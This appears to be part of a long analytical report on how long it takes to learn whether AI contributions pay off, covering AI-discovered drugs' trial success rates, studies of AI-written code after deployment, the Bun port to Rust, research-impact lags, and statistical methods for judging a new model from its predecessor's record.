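An individual drug's success depends heavily on luck, so analysts have tried to calculate success rates across many drugs. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. They found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, well above the historical average, and about 40% in Phase II, roughly the same as for other drugs. They warned that the sample was small. The drugs counted had finished their trials by early 2024, and the AI work behind them is older.

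According to newer figures that have circulated in 2026, companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. The business news site PYMNTS reports these figures and cautions that they come from "limited clinical data", but it doesn't say who compiled them or how many trials they cover. The 29% matches the industry average that BioSpace attributes to PitchBook, whose analysis appears in *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025). However, PitchBook's figure for AI companies was 40%. The 45% may be a later PitchBook estimate, but the matching industry average is the only evidence for this.

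BioSpace gives the number of trials behind PitchBook's 40% success rate, reporting that AI-focused companies had completed just ten clinical trials. If all ten were Phase II trials, four succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 12% to 74%. Even if each trial had only the ordinary 29% chance of success, four or more of the ten would succeed about a third of the time. Wright and colleagues nevertheless write that AI is "potentially doubling historical norms".

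The 45% is hard to use without the number of trials behind it. Five successes in 11 trials would give 45%, so one more success after PitchBook's count could explain the entire increase. With nine successes in 20 trials, the interval would run from 23% to 68%. The interval around a 45% success rate would exclude 29% only with about 40 completed trials, and then only narrowly.

The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Singh notes that several AI companies "deprioritised" clinical programmes in 2025, which can mean that the company lacked money or that the drug didn't work. Counting two such programmes as failures, rather than leaving them out, lowers the rate from four in ten to four in 12, or 33%.

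The best available comparison comes from a 2026 report by the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, as summarised by Roland. IQVIA compared programmes at small biotech companies that used AI with programmes at similar companies that didn't, and checked that AI was really involved. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had gone through Phase III to analyse. Roland describes the AI group as relatively small but doesn't give the number of programmes, so his summary isn't enough to calculate a confidence interval for the 75%.

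IQVIA compared similar groups and found no gap in Phase II, which casts doubt on reading the 45% as an effect of AI. The 29% is an average over the whole industry, including large companies and many kinds of disease, so the gap between it and the rate for a few small AI companies could come from the kind of company or drug.

Raising the Phase I success rate from the industry's 40–65% to 75% would still be valuable. If success rates in the later phases stayed the same, 15% to 90% more of the drugs entering human trials would eventually succeed. There is less agreement on why the Phase I rate is higher. Jayatunga and colleagues argue that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, which would fit because Phase I mainly tests safety. PitchBook suggests that AI companies choose better targets. That is less convincing, because a better target should mainly make a drug more effective,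 which would show up in Phase II, where IQVIA found no advantage.

Primack and Rychlewski report that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, partly agrees. He told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because "too few AI-originated medicines have completed late-stage development". Ten trials are indeed too few to rule out an improvement, since the true success rate could be well above 29%. For the same reason, developers can't use the early record to show that AI has improved success rates. More results will help, but the drugs that finish first may not be typical of those still in trials.

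### Dividing the credit

If rentosertib succeeds, the AI would get much of the credit, although chemists made and tested the molecules, doctors ran the trials, and someone chose which disease to work on. A drug needs all of these to go right, so there is no unique way to divide the credit.

Suppose, to simplify, that a drug works only if it has the right target and a good molecule. A conventional company gets the target right 30% of the time and the molecule right 60% of the time, for a success rate of 18%. An AI company works only on well-understood targets, where it has a 50% chance of being right, and its software raises the chance of a good molecule to 72%. Its success rate is 36%. If the conventional company had adopted only the software, its success rate would have risen 3.6 percentage points, to 21.6%. If it had first switched to the easier targets, its rate would have risen to 30%,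 and adding the software would then have raised it another 6 points. Under either calculation, most of the improvement comes from choosing easier targets, but someone who sees only the 18% and the 36% might credit all of it to AI.

The current record may partly reflect easy targets. Roland finds that the largest share of IQVIA's AI programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. Zasocitinib, for example, blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in immune signalling. The FDA had already approved another drug aimed at TYK2, deucravacitinib, for psoriasis in 2022 (pharmaphorum, *Takeda plans filings for Sotyktu rival on new psoriasis data*), so Takeda had good reason to expect that blocking the enzyme would help patients.

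The two drugs have since been compared directly, which provides better evidence about the molecule. RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026) reports that more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks on zasocitinib as on deucravacitinib. Because both drugs act on the same enzyme, the choice of target can't explain the difference. But the trial can't separate the software's contribution from that of the chemists who used it, and the doses may also have affected the result.

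Rentosertib is a stronger test of AI's ability to find targets, because no one had shown that blocking TNIK helps people with IPF. The AI didn't discover the protein, which *AI Meets IPF* says "has long been investigated". PandaOmics is credited with picking it out as a promising target for this disease. People then had to decide that the suggestion was worth years of work.

Claims about speed have the same problem. In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), Zhavoronkov says that getting a drug from discovery into development normally takes about four and a half years, that doing the research in China saves roughly two years, and that adding AI can bring the total down to as little as nine to 12 months. By his figures, China's researchers and infrastructure account for slightly more than half of the time saved.

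The prices that drug companies pay also don't show how much the AI contributed. Ren says that buyers of a finished candidate look at its efficacy and safety and "don't care whether it was made using AI or by people". When drug companies hire an AI company to start a new project, they pay for both the software and the scientists who use it.

A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning new projects to teams with or without the software. Both groups would need targets of similar difficulty and the same rules for designing trials. The results would still take a decade, and the company would have replaced the software by then.

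*AI adoption hits 72 percent in pharmaceutical R&D* (Leung, 2026) reports on a survey of 50 US-based pharmaceutical executives by the bank Citi. Of these, 70% expected AI to improve success rates most through identifying targets, and only 10% expected a meaningful effect on Phase III. There is also less clinical evidence on AI's choice of targets than on its other uses, because most programmes so far started from a known target.

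### General-purpose models

None of the four drugs came from a general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT-6. Insilico used specialised programs that rank targets and generate molecules, and zasocitinib came largely from physics-based software. A successful Phase III trial of rentosertib would provide evidence about the versions of PandaOmics and Chemistry42 that Insilico used, but little evidence about chatbots that chemists consult today.

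General-purpose models have only recently become common in drug companies. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* lists the entry of Anthropic and OpenAI into biotech among that year's events. Bristol-Myers Squibb gave more than 30,000 employees access to Claude in May 2026 and Novo Nordisk followed in September, according to Pharmvestnik's *Зарубежные фармкомпании заключили 58 сделок в сфере ИИ за два года* (2026), which draws on a Reuters count of deals. Employees can use such a model for anything from designing an experiment to drafting a form. Unless the companies record which version was used and for what, nobody will be able to connect a drug's later success or failure to the model.

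Newer specialised systems have no clinical record yet either. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun off to build on its protein-structure program AlphaFold, had not disclosed a clinical candidate by mid-2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved his target for the first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

Rentosertib took about four years to go from the molecule to published Phase IIa results, and it will take more than eight to reach the end of Phase III. On roughly the same schedule, a molecule that chemists design in late 2026 with the help of a general-purpose model would have Phase IIa results around the end of 2030 and finish Phase III in about 2035. A separate Phase IIb trial would probably make the wait longer.

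## Long-run software reliability and the payoff of research

A company can start using a program the same day an AI model writes it, but evidence that the program will keep running takes much longer to collect. A short calculation gives the minimum wait, which for software that has to be very reliable can be far longer than any model stays in service.

### How long a program must run without failing

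The rule of three for counting cases has an equivalent for operating time. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, setting this probability equal to 0.05, as in the rule of three, gives

t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, a program therefore has to run for 30,000 hours without failing, which takes 3.4 years on one machine. If it fails once along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

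A program also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that only just meets the claim, failing once in 10,000 hours on average, would get through 30,000 hours without a failure only 5% of the time. Even a program ten times as reliable would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that nobody can verify the most demanding requirements in this way. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, verifying this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also showed that a record without failures gives little assurance about the future. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate (formally, who considers all rates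 equally likely) and sees t hours without a failure should give the program a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without one. After one year without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting one more year and a 10% chance of lasting nine more.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to shorten the wait by counting what assessors know before the program goes into service, for instance from checks of its design. The assessor states a probability θ that the program meets a stricter target ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. If no failures occur, the time needed to be sure of the limit λ with probability c works out as

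t = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (λ − ε)

With a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, a stricter target of one in a million hours and c = 95%, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the software meets the stricter target needs about 7,500 hours of operation, or ten months on one machine. An assessor who is 50% sure needs about 30,000 hours, and one who is only 10% sure needs about 52,000. Good prior evidence can save years, but much of it would have to come from earlier programs, which a different model may have written.

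### The RAND calculation for self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. For a developer to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3/λ) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper.

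The RAND calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although developers update the cars during testing. Zhao and colleagues point out that thoroughly retraining a component, or moving the cars to another country, can change the rate. The miles driven before the change are then evidence about the new rate only if the developer can justify an assumption about how the two rates are related.

For this kind of failure, developers can pay for a larger fleet and finish the test before the next update. If the system is replaced at intervals of R, the test needs 3/(λR) copies running at once. About 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months, and seven machines could run the program in the earlier example for its 30,000 hours in the same time.

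### What more copies cannot speed up

Running more copies of a program helps find failures triggered by unusual inputs, because a thousand copies process about a thousand times as many inputs per day as one. It doesn't help find failures that depend on how long a copy has been running. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generators of a Boeing 787 could shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in their control software would overflow. A thousand aircraft running for 100 days each would have accumulated 2.4 million hours without revealing this fault.

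Slow memory leaks behave similarly. In 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, fixed a bug that leaked about 6.5 kilobytes of memory each time a certain function ran. A server that called the function once a minute would take about 15 weeks to leak a gigabyte. Anyone who measured memory use could find the leak in an hour, but someone who only counted crashes would have to wait for one, however many servers they had.

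Engineers can simulate some of a program's ageing by setting a test machine's clock ahead or loading it with ten years of data. They can't do this for changes that other people have yet to make. A library the program uses may drop a function in four years, or a new employee may misunderstand the code and break it. Running many copies of the program today can't show how well it will cope with such changes.

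Even for failures triggered by inputs, running a thousand copies of a program rarely provides a thousand independent tests, because the copies share the same code and often process similar data, so one event can stop them all. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a related problem, in which failures of a single program come in clusters. Successive inputs are often alike, so a program that meets one it can't handle may fail on the next few as well. In their model, each test fails with probability x, and a failure is followed by another with probability r. The probability that n tests all succeed is

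(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

If x is 1% and the tests are independent (r = x), a program passes 300 tests in a row only 5% of the time, so a clean record is good evidence against a failure rate that high. If r is 90%, the same program passes all 300 tests 73% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring this down to 5%. If r is 100%, a program either always works or always fails during the test, so every test after the first adds no information. Clustering makes long clean runs more common among unreliable programs, even though it doesn't change their average failure rate.

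### Following AI-written code after it is accepted

A record of 30,000 hours without a failure covers only one program, and the model that wrote it may have written thousands, so an evaluator has to follow many of them to judge the model. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with code in public repositories, where every later change is recorded. They followed pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge into the code.

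Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes to agents' and people's pull requests in the first 30 days. They counted a later pull request as a fix if it was labelled as one, changed at least one of the same files, and repaired a problem the earlier one had introduced. Two people judged a sample of the pairs and a language model judged the rest. They found that 3.68% of the agents' pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of those from people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes found came in the first week, but the study was too short to measure how many come in the second year.

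Xia and Miller followed lines of code for longer. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. They estimated that agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, but the estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 108%. Results also varied greatly between projects. Agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more of their pull requests without review. The record of an agent's code therefore partly reflects how carefully people checked it.

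Unlike outside researchers, Google can observe its own code in service. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.52 million changes that Google's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools log whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of text as it is entered. AI-written C++ failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but developers reverted it about 0.9 times as often. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be settled before submission. This ratio isn't adjusted for size, and the median AI-written change had 89 lines against 33 for a human one, so longer changes may explain part of it.

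Differences in resource use emerged gradually after deployment. Over the year, the computing time used by mostly AI-written functions grew to 1.31 times its starting level and their memory use to 1.36 times, while both grew to 1.25 times for human-written functions. A test suite that checks only for correct answers would miss this growth, which Google pays for as long as the code runs.

Reverts are the easiest outcome to count, but revert rates differ by tool, and an average over all agents would hide the difference. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted commits (recorded changes) from Claude Code 32% less often than human commits, and commits from another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often.

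| Study | Source of the AI code | Follow-up | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | five agents, December 2024 to July 2025 | 30 days | human pull requests in the same repositories | 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix |
| Rahman and colleagues | the same five agents, up to August 2025 | at least five months | human code in the same repositories | supervised agents' code lasts longer; no clear difference for Devin |
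| Xia and Miller | several agents, May 2025 to May 2026 | up to 13 months | human code in the same repositories | similar rate of change overall, more bug fixes |
| Tran and colleagues | several generations of models at Google, April 2025 to April 2026 | up to 12 months | human-written C++ at Google | fewer reverts, more build failures, higher running costs |

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems instead of lines of code. They ran automatic checkers on 302,600 AI-written commits and found 484,366 problems, 89.3% of which made the code harder to maintain without making it wrong. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. That figure combines problems introduced years ago with problems introduced weeks ago, which developers have had little time to fix. The dataset includes only AI-written commits,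 so it can't show whether people's mistakes last longer.

Repositories record what developers changed, but not how hard the changes were. An experiment can measure that difficulty directly by having one group of developers extend code that another group wrote. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites such an experiment with 151 professional developers, which found no significant difference between code written with and without AI assistance. This is better evidence about maintenance by other people than a count of later edits, although the experiment's tasks are much shorter than years of upkeep.

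### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement methods. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis on the same code, 22 of which compared code from the autonomous agent Devin with human code across repositories. Treating every line as independent, they found that developers modified Devin's code sooner in 15 of the 22. That number fell to three when they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, no more than they found after randomly shuffling the labels. Results were more consistent for agents that work under a developer's supervision, whose code lasted longer than human code in most versions.

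Copied code can have an even larger effect. Many projects store third-party libraries alongside their own code and replace them all at once. In Rahman and colleagues' data, including such files raised the share of modified lines from 30.1% to 50.3% for human-written code but hardly changed it for agent-written code.

Studies also differ on who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own pull requests. Rahman and colleagues report that an earlier study by Sawada and others found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents created. Both figures can be true because the first covers only bug fixes within 30 days and the second covers all later work on a file. But evaluators estimating what AI-written code costs its owners would reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used.

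None of these records can be tied to a single model. Researchers usually identify an agent's work by a bot account, a branch name or a signature in the commit, which shows which product was used but not which model. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from a changing mix of model generations. They also found that some faults depend on the instructions. In a test on 50 functions, telling the model which inefficiencies to avoid reduced the average number of warnings per function from 1.26 to 1.12, so even a record for one model would partly reflect its prompts.

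The records are also old. Rahman and colleagues and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied agents' contributions from before 2 August 2025, so all of that code predates GPT-5. OpenAI had removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT by the time the two papers came out in autumn 2026. Yet none of the studies in the table followed code for much more than a year, so they provide no evidence about failures in a program's third year.

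### The Bun port

For one large piece of AI-written software, we know which model wrote it and when. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

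Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to move to Rust because its compiler rejects many of the kinds of memory errors that Bun had had for years. He estimates that the translation would have taken a small team a year. The model did it in 11 days, and the API cost was about $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

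Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the change and not the first copy's reasoning. One reviewing copy caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Finally, the Rust version had to pass Bun's existing test suite of about a million checks, which worked for both versions because it was written in TypeScript.

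These checks quickly showed whether the new version does what the old one did. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), an independent developer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a version number that Bun had not yet officially released, which supports the first part of Sumner's claim. Other users could then get the Rust version only as a canary build, an early release for willing testers.

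Three weeks of use in a popular tool can amount to millions of operating hours, enough to expose many failures that depend on inputs. But every copy ran the same application, which may use only some of Bun's functions, and three weeks is too short for slow leaks or outdated dependencies to cause trouble. It will take longest to learn whether people can maintain more than a million lines that a model wrote in 11 days. Sumner chose a close translation partly so that his team would recognize the code, and planned to make it more typical of Rust over time. If this goes well, much of the credit will belong to the people who designed the original program and wrote its tests.

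Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, less than two months after Sumner published his account. A team planning a similar translation that autumn could learn a good deal from his procedure, but the model he used already had a successor. The old Zig version provides a baseline, so anyone can measure whether the port made Bun more reliable by comparing the crashes and leaks reported per month before and after the change, allowing for growth in use.

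### Whether research is right and whether it matters

A proof assistant or a repeated experiment can often show within months whether a research result is correct, but how useful the result is depends on what other researchers later do with it. A model can therefore be replaced after many of its results have been confirmed but before any have proved useful.

Citations are the usual measure of usefulness, and they come later for novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles published in 2001 and classed a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely after only a few years. Comparing two models' research ideas by early citations would therefore favor the model with more conventional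 ideas.

Some papers attract little attention for decades and then suddenly a great deal. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for such cases in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. One of the clearest is a 1958 method for making graphite oxide, which took off around 2007, when chemists needed it to produce graphene. No panel of experts could have predicted this in 1958, because nobody had yet isolated graphene. Ke and colleagues found no sharp line between such papers and ordinary ones, so these long delays are the far end of a continuous range.

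In medicine, the most quoted figure for the time from research to practice is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* and found that few were comparable, because they measured the time between different events. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) took treatments that had become the subject of a highly cited clinical study and measured the time from each treatment's first description to that study. The middle half of the treatments took 14 to 44 years, and the median was 24 years, or 48 model generations if a new model is released every six months.

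These lags cover only ideas that succeeded, so they show how long a useful discovery takes to be proven useful, but not what share of discoveries ever are. If a model's hypothesis has led to nothing after 24 years, we still can't conclude that it was worthless, since half of the successful treatments took longer.

A hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist, a research system built on Gemini 2.0, illustrates the difference between the two questions. In early 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer was that the pieces take tails from several kinds of viruses that infect bacteria, which lets them enter a wider range of hosts. The group had already found this in unpublished experiments, so they could tell at once that the answer was right. The hypothesis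 was less original than some early coverage suggested, because the system had been given a 2023 paper from the same group that described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses.

The mechanism's practical value is still unknown. Mobile DNA can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous or resistant to antibiotics, so understanding the mechanism may eventually help researchers slow the spread of these genes, but that would take years of further work. About five weeks after announcing the co-scientist, Google released Gemini 2.5, the successor to the model it ran on. Even a medical success in 2040 would be weak evidence of what the AI contributed, because the laboratory had made the discovery without it. The group could check the AI's answer immediately only because they already knew the answer. An untested hypothesis could contribute more, but researchers would still have to run the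 first experiment.

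## What an old system's record shows about its replacement

Users can learn about a new model from the old one's record only if they assume something about how the two are related. They may assume that the models are similar, which makes the old success rate a reasonable guess at the new model's, or they may assume only that the new model is no worse.

Regulators in other fields accept arguments of this kind. A company can bring many new medical devices to the American market by showing the FDA that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold there. French railway law requires any change to leave safety at least as high as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers in several industries rely on such premises, but that nobody seemed to have defined them formally or studied how strong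 a conclusion they support.

### Models as products of one development process

A company that has built several reliable systems often asks customers to trust the next one because the same people built it in the same way. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues turn this argument into a two-stage Bayesian model in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018). In the first stage, the development process gives each system a failure probability drawn from a common distribution. In the second, the system meets a series of demands (occasions on which it has to work) and fails on each with that probability. Nobody knows the common distribution, so the assessor starts with beliefs about it and updates them with the record of every earlier system. The updated beliefs give a forecast for the next system before anyone has tested it.

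An old system's record is therefore evidence about the new system only because it is evidence about the developer's process. The number of earlier systems thus matters more than the length of each record. In one example, every system is either perfect or fails once in a thousand demands, and the assessor starts with a 5% probability that fewer than 90% of the systems the process produces are perfect. If ten earlier systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failing, that probability falls to 2.1%. Running each of the ten for a hundred times as many demands without failure barely lowers it further, but 50 systems with 10,000 failure-free demands each lower it to about 0.05%.

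The same limit applies to a forecast for an AI model. Suppose that the true success rates of a developer's models follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and that outcomes have established the rates of k earlier models exactly. If the analyst has no other information about the average, the forecast for the next model has a standard deviation of

τ√(1 + 1/k)

If the only earlier model succeeded in 60% of cases and τ is 10 percentage points, the 95% range for its successor runs from 32% to 88%. Another million outcomes from the old model would not narrow this range. Five earlier models with an average of 60% would narrow it to between 39% and 81%. Even an unlimited number of earlier models with that average would narrow it only to between 40% and 80%.

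These ranges assume that the analyst knows τ. An analyst who instead estimates τ from the same five models, at 10 points, should widen the range to about 30% to 90%. With only one earlier model, the analyst can't estimate τ, so the forecast depends on a guess about how much models differ.

Depending on the assessor's initial beliefs, a clean record can also increase doubt about the process. Zhao and colleagues tried a version in which assessors state very little in advance and the method assumes the worst about everything else. After ten systems with clean records, the doubt about the process rose from 5% to 5.7%. A clean record can mean that the process usually produces perfect systems, or that it produces many imperfect ones that rarely fail. Under the worst-case assumptions, the record supports the second explanation more.

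### Are successive models exchangeable?

The two-stage model treats systems as exchangeable, which means that an assessor who saw their failure rates without names or dates would have no reason to match any rate to a particular system. Zhao and colleagues consider this assumption most convincing for a product line in which one team uses the same methods and tools under similar budgets and deadlines, because the products then differ in quality only through accidents of development. The assumption is harder to defend for a broader group, such as all programs written to a certain standard, because a little more investigation might reveal systematic differences within it. Assessors may also unknowingly choose earlier systems partly for their good records.

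Successive AI models fit this assumption poorly, because developers change the training data and methods between generations, partly in response to faults that users found in the last model. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) similarly argues that, in engineering generally, designing for reliability is more like controlling a process, with repeated measurement and correction, than estimating an unknown distribution.

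The order of models' success rates provides a simple test of whether the models are exchangeable. If they are, every ranking is equally likely. Three models would each improve on the one before by chance one time in six, so that pattern is weak evidence against exchangeability. The same pattern across five models would occur one time in 120, which is strong evidence. But the test requires known outcomes for all the models, so when outcomes take a long time to arrive, the result may come years after the fifth model is released.

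Ignoring a trend can badly distort the forecast. Suppose five successive models succeeded in 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% of cases. An analyst who treats the models as exchangeable would forecast their average, 56%, for the sixth. An analyst who treats the improvements as exchangeable would add the average improvement, 7.5 points, to the latest rate and forecast 77.5%. The second forecast is more plausible, but it relies on only four improvements and assumes that the fifth will be like them. Analysts have to measure how similar successive models are.

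Zhao and colleagues point out that their mathematics also covers a single product used in many places. An industrial component may run in dozens of plants, so its record can support fairly strong claims about how it will perform in the next plant. Similarly, one model's results in 200 hospitals are good evidence about how that model will perform in another. But for predicting how its successor will perform, the 200 results count as only one observation, because they all come from one model produced by the developer's process.

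### Borrowing at reduced weight

A simpler approach is to count each old case as a fraction of a new one. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen gave this idea its standard form, the power prior, in 2000. If r is the new model's success rate, the analyst's belief about r after seeing only the old data is proportional to

L(r | old data)ᵃ × π₀(r)

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the old results if the success rate were r, and π₀ is the belief before any data. The weight a ranges from 0, where the analyst ignores the old data, to 1, where each old case counts as much as a new one.

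For successes and failures, the weight simply multiplies the old counts. If the old model succeeded in s₀ of n₀ cases and the new one in s of n, and all success rates seemed equally likely at first, the estimated rate for the new model is

(1 + s + a·s₀) / (2 + n + a·n₀)

Suppose the old model succeeded in 60 of 100 cases and the new one has succeeded in 1 of 5. Without borrowing from the old record, the new model's estimated success rate is 2/7, or 0.29. Giving the old record a weight of 0.2 adds 12 successes and 8 failures, which raises the estimate to 14/27, or 0.52. At full weight, the estimate is 62/107, or 0.58. A company that keeps a new model only if its estimated rate is at least 50% would therefore drop this one at a weight of zero and keep it at 0.2, on the same evidence.

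Giving the old system's record full weight also makes the estimate look more precise than the five new cases justify. The 95% interval is 0.04 to 0.64 without the old record, and about 0.49 to 0.67 with the old record at full weight.

The effect of a weight is clearest in how often the company's rule would accept a bad model. The next table compares two new models with true success rates of 20% and 60%, each tried on five cases.

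| Weight on the old record | Successes needed out of 5 | Chance of keeping a 20% model | Chance of keeping a 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the old model's record gets full weight, the company would keep the new model even if it failed all five cases, so the trial serves no purpose. At a weight of 0.2, the company almost never rejects a good model, but it keeps a bad one two times out of three. Whether borrowing from the old record prevents a serious mistake or causes one depends on how similar the two models actually are.

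Medical regulators deal with nearly the same problem, because manufacturers often modify a device slightly and want to use trial data from the previous version. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, the FDA asks companies to agree with it on which old data to use and how to analyze them before the new trial starts. Companies should give clinical reasons why the old and new studies are comparable. They should also calculate how often the planned trial would lead to approval of a device that doesn't work, as shown in the table for the 20% model. The old data should not be so strong that the device meets the criterion for success before the trial begins, which rules out giving them full weight in this example.

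### Choosing the weight

Experts can choose the weight before they see the new results, which at least prevents them from picking one that gives the answer they want. They could justify their choice by comparing the two systems' designs, but that comparison wouldn't directly give them a number such as 0.2.

Another option is to use the data to set the weight on the old record, giving it more weight when the old and new results agree. This works poorly when it is needed most, because a new model has few results to compare. In the example, the probability of exactly one success in five is 17% if the analyst ignores the old record and 8% if the analyst gives it full weight. That ratio of about two to one is only slight evidence for ignoring the old record, but a method that picks the best-fitting weight would still set the weight to zero.

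An analyst can also derive the weight from how much earlier models differed, which connects the power prior with the two-stage model. If success rates vary between models with standard deviation τ, the old record is worth approximately

1 / (1/n₀ + 2τ²/(r(1 − r)))

cases of the new model. With 100 old cases, a success rate of 60% and τ of 10 points, this comes to 11 cases, or a weight of 0.11. If models differ by only 2 points, the same record is worth 75 cases. Collecting more old outcomes has little effect when models differ a lot. With τ at 10 points, even a million old cases would be worth only 12 new ones.

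This is the best justified of the three ways to choose a weight, but it requires an estimate of τ. Only a developer that knows the outcomes for several earlier models can make that estimate. The estimate applies only to the kind of work those outcomes cover, because two models may perform almost identically on routine code and very differently on research ideas.

### When the new system is only known to be no worse

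Littlewood and colleagues developed a method for assessors who can't say how similar two systems are but have some confidence that the new one is no worse. Their typical case is a nuclear plant replacing the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. The new software has to do the same job in the same plant, and its developers have tried to improve on the old version.

Let p be the old system's probability of failure on a demand, which the assessor knows from long experience, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. The assessor claims nothing else. In the worst case consistent with these two numbers, the new system has a probability c of being exactly as good as the old one and a probability 1 − c of failing every time. Its expected failure probability is therefore at most

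c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

If the old system fails once in a thousand demands and the assessor is 90% confident of the improvement, the bound is 0.1009, about a hundred times the old failure probability. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt. At 99% confidence the bound is 0.011, and the assessor would need 99.9% confidence to reduce it to about twice the old failure probability. Even a long and excellent record of the old system therefore supports only a weak claim about the new one unless the assessor is almost certain of the improvement.

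A few tests without a failure greatly lower the worst-case bound, because it allows for a new system that fails every time, and such a system can't pass even one test. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in a thousand demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The bound on the new system's probability of failure starts at 0.11, then falls to 0.005 after ten tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after a thousand. The main benefit of the premise that the new system is probably no worse is that a modest number of tests can support a claim close to the old system's level.

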